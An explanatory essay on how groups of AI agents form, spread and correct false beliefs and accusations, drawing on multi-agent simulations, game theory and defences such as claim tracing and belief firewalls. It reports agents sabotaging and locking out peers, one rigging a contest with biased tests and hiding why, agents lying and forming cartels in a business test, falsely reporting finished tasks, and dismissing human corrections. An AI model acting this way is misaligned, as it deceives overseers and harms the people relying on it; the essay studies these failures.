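When sabotage is possible, innocent explanations also become less convincing. A saboteur would claim a technical fault too, so the other agents had little reason to take Claude Code's word for it. But they should have trusted the staff's explanation much more, rather than treating it as another player's excuse, because the staff ran the system and weren't playing.

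Voting on weak evidence can still be reasonable if a mistake is cheap. Let $p$ be the chance that the suspect is a saboteur, $b$ the benefit of excluding a saboteur for a day and $c$ the cost of excluding an innocent agent. Voting the suspect out is worthwhile if:

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If removing a saboteur does twice as much good as excluding an innocent agent does harm, the agents should vote out anyone with more than a 33% chance of being a saboteur. That includes a suspect with a 38% chance, even though 62% of such suspects are innocent. A later reader therefore can't tell from the vote alone whether the agent was guilty. If the agents recorded the vote as "excluded for a day on weak evidence", the record would stay true even if the suspect turned out to be innocent.

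Outside a game, a wrong accusation can do much more harm, and sabotage is usually much less likely. The Village's agents probably wouldn't have voted GPT-5 out over its indentation if nobody had told them to expect saboteurs. But agents at work also receive warnings about attackers, and Opus 4.6 had just suffered a real break-in. The break-in gave GLM-5.2 good reason to watch for more attempts to take the mana, but much less reason to suspect the creditors, who had been expecting their money since before it happened.

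### Emergence World

The New York AI company Emergence has put groups of agents in simulated societies where accusations can have more serious consequences. *Emergence World* (2026) describes the first study, in which the agents spent 15 days governing themselves by vote. Four of the five worlds each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mix of models.

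Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* compared simulated worlds that differed only in the model behind the agents. Each world had ten agents with the same set of roles, including a conflict mediator and a risk researcher, and the rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. The outcomes ranged from stable government to the collapse of the entire population. Because each model was run only once, the results can't show how much of the difference was due to chance. Agents influence one another, so an early accusation in one run might make it end differently from another run of the same model.

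Emergence published the results of a second study, Emergence World 2, on 15 September 2026. It lasted 16 days and had 80 agents in eight worlds, as SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) reports. Seven worlds each ran on a single model:

- Claude Opus 4.8
- GPT-5.5
- Gemini 3.5 Flash
- Grok 4.3
- Qwen 3.7 Max
- DeepSeek v4 Pro
- Mistral Medium 3.5

The agents in the eighth world ran on a mix of models. They also had an economy with a central bank and a reputation system, so they had something to lose if others thought badly of them.

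华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese-language news item credited to Bloomberg, reports that during the study, Emergence introduced what it called "black swan" events, such as phishing attacks and disinformation. In one scenario it designed, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent, presumably by removing it from the simulation.

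The vote shows that newer agents can impose a severe penalty based on an unchecked claim. It is less clear that they misread an accident as a betrayal, because the published description leaves out what the victim had supposedly done. It also leaves unclear whether Emergence planted the false information or the agents produced it themselves. If Emergence planted it, the vote is evidence of how agents respond to disinformation, much like the experiments with fabricators. Otherwise, the case is closer to the sabotage game.

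The news item doesn't give the number of such votes or name the model or models that cast them. One vote in one of eight worlds would mean something very different from a vote in every world. SmarterArticles reports that Emergence released log data from the first study, but that by late September 2026 it had announced the second study's full transcripts without releasing them. Other researchers so far couldn't trace the claim from its first appearance to the vote.

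The agents had words for careful checking. In the mixed world they used "cold read" 1,472 times for a check by someone with no stake in the result. Agents running on OpenAI's model used "clean null" for a search that properly established that something was absent. Opus 4.5 could have asked for a cold read of its conversation with aydi. But a group that often talks about checking doesn't necessarily check, and it isn't clear whether the agents that voted to kill a colleague used either term.

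Mistral agents also warned one another that "the ledger remembers", meaning that others would judge them on their past behaviour. Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports more than 5,000 uses of the phrase. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, notes that agents soon used such expressions without explaining them. A reputation system can discourage cheating if its records are accurate. But if the ledger wrongly records that Claude Code lied about a technical fault, agents that rely on it will keep punishing Claude Code for a lie it never told.

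Unexplained shorthand can also make it hard to trace how an accusation began. In the first days of the second study, human reviewers couldn't follow about 55% of the messages from Gemini agents, 50% from OpenAI agents, more than 40% from Claude agents and about 20% from DeepSeek agents. Messages from Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly understandable. In the loan case, an outsider could compare GLM-5.2's warnings with the messages they described because both were in plain English.

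## How a mistaken accusation turns into lasting conflict

An agent that thinks a colleague has betrayed it may retaliate, for example by not doing its share of joint work. If the colleague did nothing wrong, it sees this as an unprovoked breach and has a reason to retaliate in turn. Once it does, both agents have real grievances, even though the original betrayal was imaginary. Game theorists have studied this process since the 1980s with a simple model called the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

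### How one misreading starts a feud

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. For example, the players could be two agents, each deciding whether to do its half of a task. The table shows one player's points.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
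| Player defects | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so two players who meet only once will both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If they meet repeatedly, they can do better by making their cooperation depend on what the other did before. In tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy of this kind, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

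Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever if they never make a mistake. In this example, player A misreads B's move in round 2 and thinks that B defected:

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's points | B's points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Cooperate | Cooperate (A sees a defection) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
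| 5 | Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, A punishes B for something that didn't happen. B retaliates in round 4, and A retaliates in round 5. The players now take turns defecting and average 2.5 points each per round. A second misreading can end the feud, or it can make things worse by leaving both players defecting in the same round, for 1 point each.

In the long run, the average falls to 2.25. Each player copies the other's last move, so a move travels back and forth between them like a message. Two such messages are always in circulation, one started by each player. A misreading changes one of them from "cooperate" to "defect" or back again. After enough misreadings in both directions, each message is equally likely to be either, and the four possible outcomes of a round are equally common:

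$$\frac{R+S+T+P}{4} = \frac{3+0+5+1}{4} = 2.25$$

*Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players who choose at random do just as well. The error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so making errors rarer only delays the decline. If players misread 1% of moves, their expected score falls to 2.58 points per round after 50 rounds and 2.38 after 100. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat does much worse with any noise, however little, and proposed adding some unconditional generosity.

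### Forgiving some of the offences

A generous player sometimes cooperates after a defection. It can't do this too often, or its partner will gain by defecting. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, gives a formula from the game theorists Nowak and Sigmund for the best share of defections to forgive:

$$q = \min\left(1-\frac{T-R}{R-S},\ \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right) = \min\left(\frac{1}{3},\ \frac{1}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{3}$$

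Each part of the formula rules out one way of exploiting a forgiving player. A partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points (5 instead of 3), but loses 3 points in the next round (0 instead of 3) if the player retaliates. If the player retaliates two-thirds of the time, the partner loses 2 points on average, which cancels the gain. If the player forgives more than a third of defections, the partner therefore comes out ahead by defecting occasionally.

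A partner that always defects gets 5 points when the player forgives and 1 when the player doesn't. Forgiving half the time would give this partner an average of 3 points, as much as it could earn by cooperating. The one-third limit is stricter, so it applies.

This much forgiveness ends most feuds quickly. A misreading leads to two retaliations on average, counting both players, and only 13% of misreadings lead to five or more. If players misread 1% of moves, they average about 2.98 points per round in the long run, compared with 2.25 without forgiveness.

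But generosity works less well when players often misread each other. *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors* (Boyd and Mathew, 2021) notes that nobody has shown generosity to sustain cooperation in such conditions. Generosity can also fail because players that always cooperate do well among generous players and can become common, and players that always defect can then exploit them.

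### Accepting punishment

Another remedy is contrition. A contrite player that defects by accident doesn't strike back when its partner retaliates. Suppose B means to do its half of the work in round 2 but a technical fault stops it. In round 3, A defects as a punishment while B cooperates. B knows why A did this and doesn't retaliate, so both cooperate again in round 4.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found that generosity was highly effective when the other players hadn't adapted to errors. When they had, contrition restored cooperation even faster, without the risk of exploitation. The errors in that study were mistakes in carrying out a choice, which a player can recognise as its own.

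Contrition fails when the accused player doesn't know of any offence. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, worked through the case where A only imagines that B defected:

| Round | What happens | How A sees B | How B sees A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Both cooperate, but A misreads B | B broke the deal | A kept the deal |
| 3 | A defects, B cooperates | B accepted its punishment | A broke the deal for no reason |
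| 4 | A cooperates, B defects | B broke the deal for no reason | A accepted its punishment |
| 5 | A defects, B cooperates | B accepted its punishment | A broke the deal for no reason |

The players take turns defecting, just as two tit-for-tat players would, and average 2.5 points. Both are willing to make amends for their own offences, but neither believes it has committed one. Each also mistakes the other's cooperation for an admission of guilt.

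Herrera and Kydd (2023), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, looked for strategies that could end such a feud without agreement on who started it. One strategy, which shares the paper's name, normally retaliates but cooperates after two rounds of mutual defection. It also cooperates if it alone defected in one round and only the other player defected in the next. In the example above, A alone would defect in round 3 and only the other player would defect in round 4, so A would cooperate in round 5 and the feud would end.

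Herrera and Kydd tested nine strategies in a computer tournament with payoffs of 6, 5, 2 and 1. When both kinds of error had a 10% chance, two contrite players averaged 2.17 points, barely more than the 2 points for constant mutual defection. Two players using the new strategy, Don't Look Back in Anger, averaged 3.89. Against a partner that always defected, however, it earned only 1.67 points, while the partner earned 3.18. Forgiving without an apology helps two well-meaning players, but a player that does so loses more points when its partner really is hostile.

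A third party can also settle the dispute. Boyd and Mathew modelled players that sometimes defect but believe they cooperated, much like an agent that has forgotten a promise. The wronged partner asks an arbitrator what happened, and both players accept the verdict. Even a wrong verdict ends the quarrel, because the players then agree on whose turn it is to accept a defection.

The arbitrator still has to be right fairly often, or cheating will be worthwhile. Boyd and Mathew found that when cooperating gives the partner three times what the cooperator gives up, the arbitrator must be right about 75% of the time if errors are rare and about 80% if they are common. Tossing a coin doesn't work, and neither does asking colleagues who know only what the accuser told them.

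### What a shared false belief adds

An ordinary misreading affects one move. An agent playing tit-for-tat responds only to its partner's last move, so it forms no lasting opinion of its partner. But a note such as "B breaks its promises" in an agent's memory file can lead the agent to misread many more of B's moves.

Suppose two agents each forgive a third of the defections they see, but both have such notes about the other. Each sometimes mistakes the other's cooperation for defection, but never the reverse. The table gives their long-run averages.

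| Share of cooperative moves misread | Average points per round |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.98 |
| 10% | 2.81 |
| 30% | 2.48 |
| 100% | 1.89 |

Generosity copes well with an occasional mistake, but much less well with a belief that keeps producing new ones.

The belief also makes the mistakes one-sided. Herrera and Kydd note that tit-for-tat once won a tournament with errors in both directions because players sometimes ended their feuds by mistaking a defection for cooperation. An agent that believes its colleague is hostile is unlikely to make that helpful mistake. It may even treat a friendly act as a trick, as the Village's agents did with offers to help repay a loan. If two tit-for-tat players make only hostile misreadings, their average score eventually falls to 1 point rather than 2.25.

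Colleagues who believe the accusation may retaliate too. If A tells three other agents that B broke a promise, four agents now have a reason to defect against B. If each independently forgives a third of offences, the chance that all four forgive this one is about 1%. B will probably face several defections at once despite having done nothing wrong. It could reasonably conclude that the others are acting together against it, and the group would then have a second accusation to argue about.

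Repetition can also make one offence look like several. A cautious agent might retaliate only after two offences in a row. If it misreads 1% of moves independently, the chance that it misreads two given moves in a row is 1 in 10,000. But if it counts a colleague's report of the first offence as a second offence, one misreading is enough to make it retaliate. The chance then rises to 1 in 100, and waiting for a second offence protects the agent no better than tit-for-tat, which retaliates after one.

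Unlike the players in these games, real agents can ask each other what happened. But being able to talk doesn't guarantee cooperation. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic also tested what agents do when their instructions conflict, in an experiment published in August 2026 and inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Each run had three agents, all using the same Claude model. Each agent had its own computer and an instruction to rewrite a program on a fourth, shared computer in a new programming language, which was different for each agent. None of them knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs for each model.

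The agents soon found that something kept undoing their work. Whichever model they ran on, they quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another and protect their own work, and their methods became more aggressive over time. They stopped one another's programs, locked one another out of the shared computer and disguised their own programs as harmless ones or as another agent's.

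Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs never settled. In describing the results, Anthropic gives an exact share only for truces between Mythos 5 agents.

| Model | How the runs ended |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unsettled after four hours. |
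| Claude Opus 4.8 | Most settled within two hours. |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours. In some, one agent won by force, then the agents undid this and agreed a truce. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, mostly within two hours. Some of these truces also followed a win by force. |

The 98% figure corresponds to about 118 of 120 runs, but it describes only how they ended. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace. More capable agents could also take forceful action faster.

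Agents reached a truce when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't simply hostile. In many of these runs, they left written apologies, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it was the one that had behaved badly.

Some truces served the agents better than the people who had instructed them. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program perform best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and tried to hide why it chose them. After it won, the other two agents gave up on their own instructions, which ended the fight, but no human had approved the agreement.

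### A real conflict and a mistaken motive

The agents were right that they had a conflict. The program couldn't be moved to three different languages at once, so at least two of the agents had to fail or get new instructions, and knowing one another's motives perfectly wouldn't have changed that.

The agents were wrong about why the others were in their way. Each was following its own instructions, and at first it damaged its colleagues' work only as a side effect. Once the agents began to sabotage one another, however, the obstruction became deliberate. As in the repeated game, an imaginary offence was followed by real ones, so an agent that looked only at the last hour would have found plenty of evidence for its original accusation.

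Each agent could have reached this false belief without hearing it from the others, since all three ran on the same model and saw similar signs of interference. The experiment therefore shows how readily agents suspect hostility, but not how they confirm one another's suspicions.

It also doesn't show how much of the sabotage came from the mistake about motives and how much from the conflict itself. Four versions of the task would help to separate them:

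| | Agents know one another's instructions | Agents don't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three target languages | Real conflict, no mistake about motives | Both, as in Anthropic's experiment |
| One target language | Neither | Possible mistake about motives, no real conflict |

Three agents unaware of one another would still overwrite one another's files even if they were all moving the program to the same language. If they fought as hard as Anthropic's agents did, conflicting goals couldn't be the main cause of the fighting. If agents with different target languages fought just as hard when they knew one another's instructions, the mistake about motives probably mattered little.

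The truces suggest that the mistake mattered, because they came after agents better understood the others' motives, while the instructions stayed the same. But the models that understood the others better may also have been better at negotiating. Correcting the mistake also may not always stop an agent from considering force. One Mythos Preview agent considered locking out the others even though it recognised that they might be "real colleagues".

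Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating partly because they repeatedly failed to consider what others were thinking. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns that as developers train agents harder to complete their tasks, smaller misunderstandings may be enough to cause conflict, even among agents that are supposed to work together.

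### What a count of betrayals measures

Researchers who run simulated societies may want to count how often each model betrays others, because there are few alternative measures. Anderson notes that the reports developers publish with new models contain very few tests of how agents behave in groups.

A raw count of defections can be a misleading measure of hostility. In the tit-for-tat example, one misreading in round 2 leads to 18 defections by round 20, nine by each player, even though neither would ever defect first against a partner it saw cooperating. A player that twice exploited an always-forgiving partner would be more hostile than either of them but would have a count of only two.

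The pattern of moves says more than the total. Suppose a hostile agent defects in 90% of rounds and a well-meaning agent caught in a feud defects in 50%. Each defection multiplies the odds that an agent is hostile by 1.8, and each act of cooperation multiplies them by 0.2. After four of each, the odds are:

$$1.8^4 \times 0.2^4 \approx 0.017$$

The agent is therefore much less likely to be hostile than it seemed at the start. A researcher who counted only the four defections would multiply the odds of hostility by 10.5 and reach the opposite conclusion.

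In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), simulated players that estimated one another's dispositions often identified selfish partners after a few interactions. They took longer to distinguish partners that always help from those that help only in return, because both kinds cooperate at first.

With language-model agents, researchers can also compare the records with what an agent believed when it acted:

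| What the partner had done | What the agent believed | How to count the agent's defection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | The partner defected | Retaliation |
| Cooperated | The partner defected | Retaliation for an imagined offence |
| Cooperated | The partner cooperated | Unprovoked breach |

An agent's defection is good evidence of a hostile disposition only if the agent didn't believe it was retaliating. If it was retaliating for an imagined offence, researchers should trace where the false belief came from. They need to look at what the agent wrote before it acted, because it could invent a grievance afterwards as an excuse. They could also replay the episode with the false belief removed from the agent's memory. If the agent then cooperates, the belief probably caused the defection.

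Sometimes the cause is the model's training. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents compete to make money, Claude agents lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. A change in behaviour that follows a change in training is much better evidence about a model's disposition than a count from a single simulation.

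Mistakenly believing it has been wronged doesn't excuse everything an agent does in response. An agent playing tit-for-tat answers one defection with one defection, but some of Anthropic's agents responded to interference with their files by locking their colleagues out altogether. Even if they believed the interference was deliberate, they reacted severely on little evidence. Researchers should therefore record the severity of each retaliation separately from its motive, since an agent that means no harm but overreacts to suspected offences can do as much damage as a hostile one.

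## What corrects a shared false belief and what fails to

Telling agents the truth doesn't always correct them. After the Village's agents had spent a day looking for a hallucinated document, humans told them it didn't exist. According to Kozobarich, the agents took this for gaslighting, an attempt to make them doubt their own experience. In a history of the Village, Claude Opus 4.5 later described the episode as the moment when the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". This account gave later agents a reason to reject corrections too.

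Kozobarich doesn't name the document. The episode resembles the search for the 93-person mailing list but may be a different one, because that search lasted four days.

### What the agents' logs could prove

The agents' search logs were accurate, but they would have looked the same whether the document was lost or invented. If anything, a day of failed searches was evidence that the document had never existed.

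The staff's denial was much stronger evidence. Suppose the agents are 90% sure that the document exists, or odds of 9 to 1. If the staff are right about such things 99% of the time, their denial multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.99, and the probability falls to about 8%.

But now suppose the agents think there is a 50% chance that the staff would deny the document's existence whatever the truth. The odds after the denial are then:

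$$9 \times \frac{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.01}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 4.6$$

The agents are still 82% sure. A suspicion of gaslighting therefore protects a false belief from the people best placed to correct it.

Agents shouldn't believe every denial either. Claude Opus 4.5 gave up a true account of a comment on its blog because a colleague wrongly said the comment didn't exist. In both cases, the agents needed the original record, which would exist only if the claim were true.

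| Claim | Original record | Weaker evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A document exists | The file or its version history | Logs of agents searching for it |
| A charity endorsed a tool | The charity's own email | A colleague's summary of the email |
| An agent sent a message | The mail server's log | A note in the agent's memory file |
| A colleague sabotaged the code | The code and its change history | The result of a vote |

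Records help only if agents read them. Village agents can search their history, but Kozobarich found that they write down lessons in documents and later have to learn them again. Kozobarich also cites TerraLingua, a study of a simulated world where agents could leave written artifacts for their successors. Information became more stable when later agents read and reworked these artifacts, but unread artifacts had little effect.

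### Two checks that are really one

Two agents' checks of a claim can amount to a single check if they aren't independent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty AI researchers try to trick or break a set of agents over two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had email, a chat server and control of their own computers.

Kozobarich recounts a case in which two agents counted their agreement as a second check, although both had relied on the same sign of identity. They reached the right conclusion, so they had no warning that their method was weak.

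A second check is useful only if it could expose a mistake in the first. Suppose the name on a chat account misleads agents 5% of the time. If two agents both rely on the name, both are wrong 5% of the time. If one instead writes to an address it already had on file, and this check independently fails 5% of the time, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time.

Asking an agent whether it has done something can be circular too. Shapira and colleagues document several cases in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent agreed to delete an email containing a secret but had no tool for deleting emails. It eventually reset its email client, announced that the reset was complete and lost access to its mail, without properly verifying that the secret was gone. To find out whether the email still existed, a colleague would have had to check the mailbox.

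### When a strong check comes too late

Even an accurate check can cause trouble if it arrives late. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models a group whose belief about something is a number. In its simplest form, the group's error changes like this:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t - \beta\,x_{t-\delta}$$

- $x_t$ is the error in round $t$, which is the agents' belief minus the truth.
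- $a$ is the share of the error that would remain after a round of discussion without a checker.
- $\beta$ is the strength of the correction, as a share of the error the checker saw.
- $\delta$ is the delay in rounds, so the checker responds to the error from $\delta$ rounds ago.

In the strictest case, discussion alone removes none of the error and $a$ is 1. With a delay of at least one round, the belief then settles on the truth only if:

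$$0 < \beta < 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{4\delta+2}\right)$$

The longer the delay, the weaker the correction has to be. The upper limit on its strength is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two and 0.28 for five. Discussion that moves agents towards the truth allows somewhat stronger corrections. If it removes half the error each round, the limit for a two-round delay rises from 0.62 to 0.78.

For example, suppose 200 guests are coming to an event, but the agents have believed for some time that 300 are. The table shows their belief when $a$ is 1.

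| Round | Strength 0.8, no delay | Strength 0.3, two-round delay | Strength 0.8, two-round delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 220 | 270 | 220 |
| 2 | 204 | 240 | 140 |
| 3 | 201 | 210 | 60 |
| 4 | 200 | 189 | 44 |
| 6 | 200 | 174 | 204 |
| 8 | 200 | 184 | 415 |

In the last column, the belief falls below the truth in round 2. But in round 3, the checker is still responding to the original figure of 300, so it pushes the belief down further. Later it pushes the belief too far up, and the swings grow. With a strength of 0.3, the belief overshoots a little but settles at 200.

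A late check could also lead agents to drop a correct belief about a plain matter of fact. Suppose an agent asks on Monday whether a mailing list exists, and the checker looks that day and finds none. A colleague creates one on Tuesday, but the answer "there is no list" arrives on Wednesday. The agents might then stop using a list that exists. A correction should therefore state when the checker looked.

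The evidence that delayed corrections make real agents' estimates vary more is mixed. In an experiment by Itkin, agents estimated eight quantities while a program gave them suggestions calculated from the true answers. With a correction strength of 0.5, estimates from Qwen3.6-35B varied almost five times as much when the program used errors from five rounds earlier. Five of the six models tested showed a statistically clear increase. But the program imposed the correction equation on the agents, who were told to follow its suggestions.

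Itkin then tried ordinary fact-checking with 400 questions. Three agents discussed each question with four others that always gave wrong answers, while a checker compared the three agents' answers with evidence. On one set of questions, the three agents were right 78% of the time with immediate checks and 79% with a five-round delay. On the other set, the figures were 60% and 61%. The agents declined to answer so often that Itkin couldn't tell whether the delay made their answers swing more, so the danger is proven only for the equation.

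### Where to put the checkers

Itkin uses the same model to choose where to place checkers. They are added one at a time, each where it most reduces a measure of how far random disturbances push the agents' beliefs from the truth. This method achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction for a given number of checkers.

In one example, three groups of five agents form a chain, with a single link between neighbouring groups. Placing eight checkers by this method lowered the measure from 9.1 to 2.3, compared with 2.5 for random placement and 2.9 for choosing the agents with the most connections. The best-connected agents are next to one another at the links, so checkers placed there probably duplicate one another's work. The advice is to spread checkers out and to recalculate after placing each one.

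Itkin hasn't tested the placement method with language models, and it doesn't take delay into account.

### Tracing claims from agent to agent

Xie and colleagues did test a defence on working groups of agents. Their software sits between the agents and processes each message before passing it on:

1. It splits the message into short factual claims.
2. It compares each claim with a record of claims that it has already confirmed.
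3. It passes on claims that follow from the record. If any claim contradicts the record, it returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.
4. It treats every other claim as uncertain. The "speed" mode only labels these claims as unverified, "balanced" looks up those from influential agents such as summarisers and decision-makers, and "strict" looks up all of them.

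The software also records where each claim came from, so an operator can later trace an error to its source.

Xie and colleagues planted a false message in groups of agents built with MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. They compared their software with agents that reviewed their own messages, AGrail, which screens whole messages, and a guard that controls which agent can pass work to which. The table shows averages across the frameworks and types of false message.

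| Defence | Outputs without the false claim | Usable outputs without it | Tokens per usable output | Seconds per usable output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim tracing, speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracing, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracing, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
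| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The rise from 32% to 89% is the difference between self-review and claim tracing. In a separate test without any defence, only 2.2% of outputs were free of the false claim. The 32% average makes self-review look better than it is because it includes plainly worded false claims, which seldom spread anyway. When the message presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, self-review kept it out of only 1% to 19% of outputs, depending on the framework.

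The balanced mode did almost as well as the strict mode and used about half the tokens. This is some evidence from real agents for concentrating checks on the agents whose work many others use.

Detecting errors wasn't enough to correct them. When Xie and colleagues let the software screen messages but not block them or send them back, only 3.1% of outputs were free of the false claim. The agents could carry on with a claim even after the software had found a problem with it. This version still used 34,991 tokens.

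The software performed worst with LangGraph groups. Even in strict mode, 23% of their outputs contained a false claim disguised as a security fix. The lookups also relied on a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues built. A group checking whether a partner agreed to a deal has no such reference and would need access to the partner's messages.

### Instructions and training

Using their benchmark for the Mandela effect, Xu and colleagues tested two prompts meant to make the agents themselves harder to mislead. In "cognitive anchoring", they told the model to start from its own knowledge and to justify any change of mind. In "source scrutiny", they told it to look for persuasive tactics and to treat an unnaturally neat consensus as a warning sign.

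The table shows how often GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave up a correct answer.

| Situation | No defence | Cognitive anchoring | Source scrutiny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic group, at once | 46.0% | 17.8% | 26.5% |
| Role-based group, at once | 56.0% | 17.0% | 25.2% |
| Role-based group, from memory | 33.6% | 15.2% | 14.5% |

Anchoring helps a model that already knows the answer, and the model did know it in every case counted here. It could backfire if an agent has hallucinated a document, because the agent would defend its own mistake. When the Village's agents dismissed the staff's correction, they put their own experience first without being prompted to.

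Xu and colleagues also trained a Llama 3 model on examples of successful resistance. After training, it abandoned 18.2% of its correct answers when a role-based group opposed them, down from 99.5%. But it now also abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers when the other agents supported them. It had apparently learned to reject answers because other agents supported them.

Adding examples in which colleagues were right largely solved this problem. The model then abandoned 21.5% of its correct answers when the group was misleading and only 1.1% when the group was truthful. Training can therefore make a model more resistant to bad advice without making it dismiss everyone, if the examples include good advice as well as bad.

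### Correcting a claim that has already spread

Yu and colleagues compared two precautions with two corrections in their simulated social network. The precautions applied from the start, while the corrections came after round five, when the fabricator had already stopped. All the agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025.

| Measure | Acceptance after ten rounds | Claims that all five agents accepted |
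| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official source" label on genuine web pages | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| One article refuting the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Notice to every agent that the claim is false | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The labels could hardly have helped, because the claims were about invented things that the genuine pages never mentioned. A reminder to judge evidence independently also does little when all the specific evidence is false.

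Agents might not have seen the refuting article, because a search returned only three results. By the end of round five, the fabricator had published five articles, and the honest agents could have added up to 25 more. The notice went directly to every agent, which may be why it worked better than the article. Yu and colleagues didn't test deleting the false articles.

The notice also made the groups less unanimous. Before it, almost every agent that accepted a claim belonged to a group that accepted it unanimously. Afterwards, about 60% of the agents that still accepted a claim were in groups that disagreed about it. An agent that still believes the claim might win the others back, and five more rounds may be too few to see that happen.

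The notice said only that a review had found the claim false and gave no evidence, so the agents seem to have trusted the platform's authority. A mistaken notice might persuade them just as well. Agents that suspected the platform of gaslighting, as the Village's agents suspected the staff, might ignore a correct notice. A link to the original record would let both kinds of agent check the claim.

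### Auditable belief updates

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that agents keep their beliefs in an explicit structure outside the model. Each belief has five parts:

- how strongly the agent holds it
- how uncertain it is
- the evidence for it
- the reliability of the source
- how vulnerable it is to manipulation

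Before a belief changes, a "cognitive firewall" compares the size of the change with the evidence for it. It blocks large changes that have little evidence and seem to exploit a vulnerability. The system gives agreement among agents less weight if their sources depend on one another, their messages look coordinated or they all belong to one cluster. In principle, three agents that copied a claim about a mailing list would add little support for it.

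Li and colleagues have tested a prototype firewall, although they call the evidence preliminary. In one test, a model received 1,013 deceptive requests involving text and images. It gave unsafe responses to 67.9% of them without a defence and 8.2% with the firewall. The firewall wrongly blocked 1% of harmless examples. A simpler version that relied on a language model's judgment reduced unsafe responses to 3.7% but wrongly blocked 25% of the harmless examples.

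The second test involved 400 attempts to make an agent choose a malicious tool. The attempts succeeded 6.5% of the time without protection and never with the firewall. But a simple list of trusted tools also stopped every attack without blocking any legitimate tool, so this test doesn't show that the more complicated firewall is worth having.

Both tests concern a single model's response or choice of tool, not a belief that several agents confirm to one another. Li and colleagues ran supplementary experiments closer to that problem, on sources that depend on one another and on beliefs that change over several rounds.

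### A ledger for an agreement

A group of agents can keep a ledger of important claims. Each entry needs a source, evidence, a checker and an expiry date. In an invented example, four agents are planning an event on 20 June. On 3 June, agent A announces in the chat that the local library will lend them its hall.

| Field | 3 June | 4 June | 9 June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | The library will lend us its hall | The library may lend us its hall | The library will lend us its hall |
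| Source | Agent A | The librarian | The librarian |
| Evidence | None | Email of 2 June in the shared inbox: "We can probably offer you the hall" | Email of 9 June confirming the booking |
| Checker | Nobody | Agent C | Agent C |
| Expires | 5 June | 10 June | 18 June |

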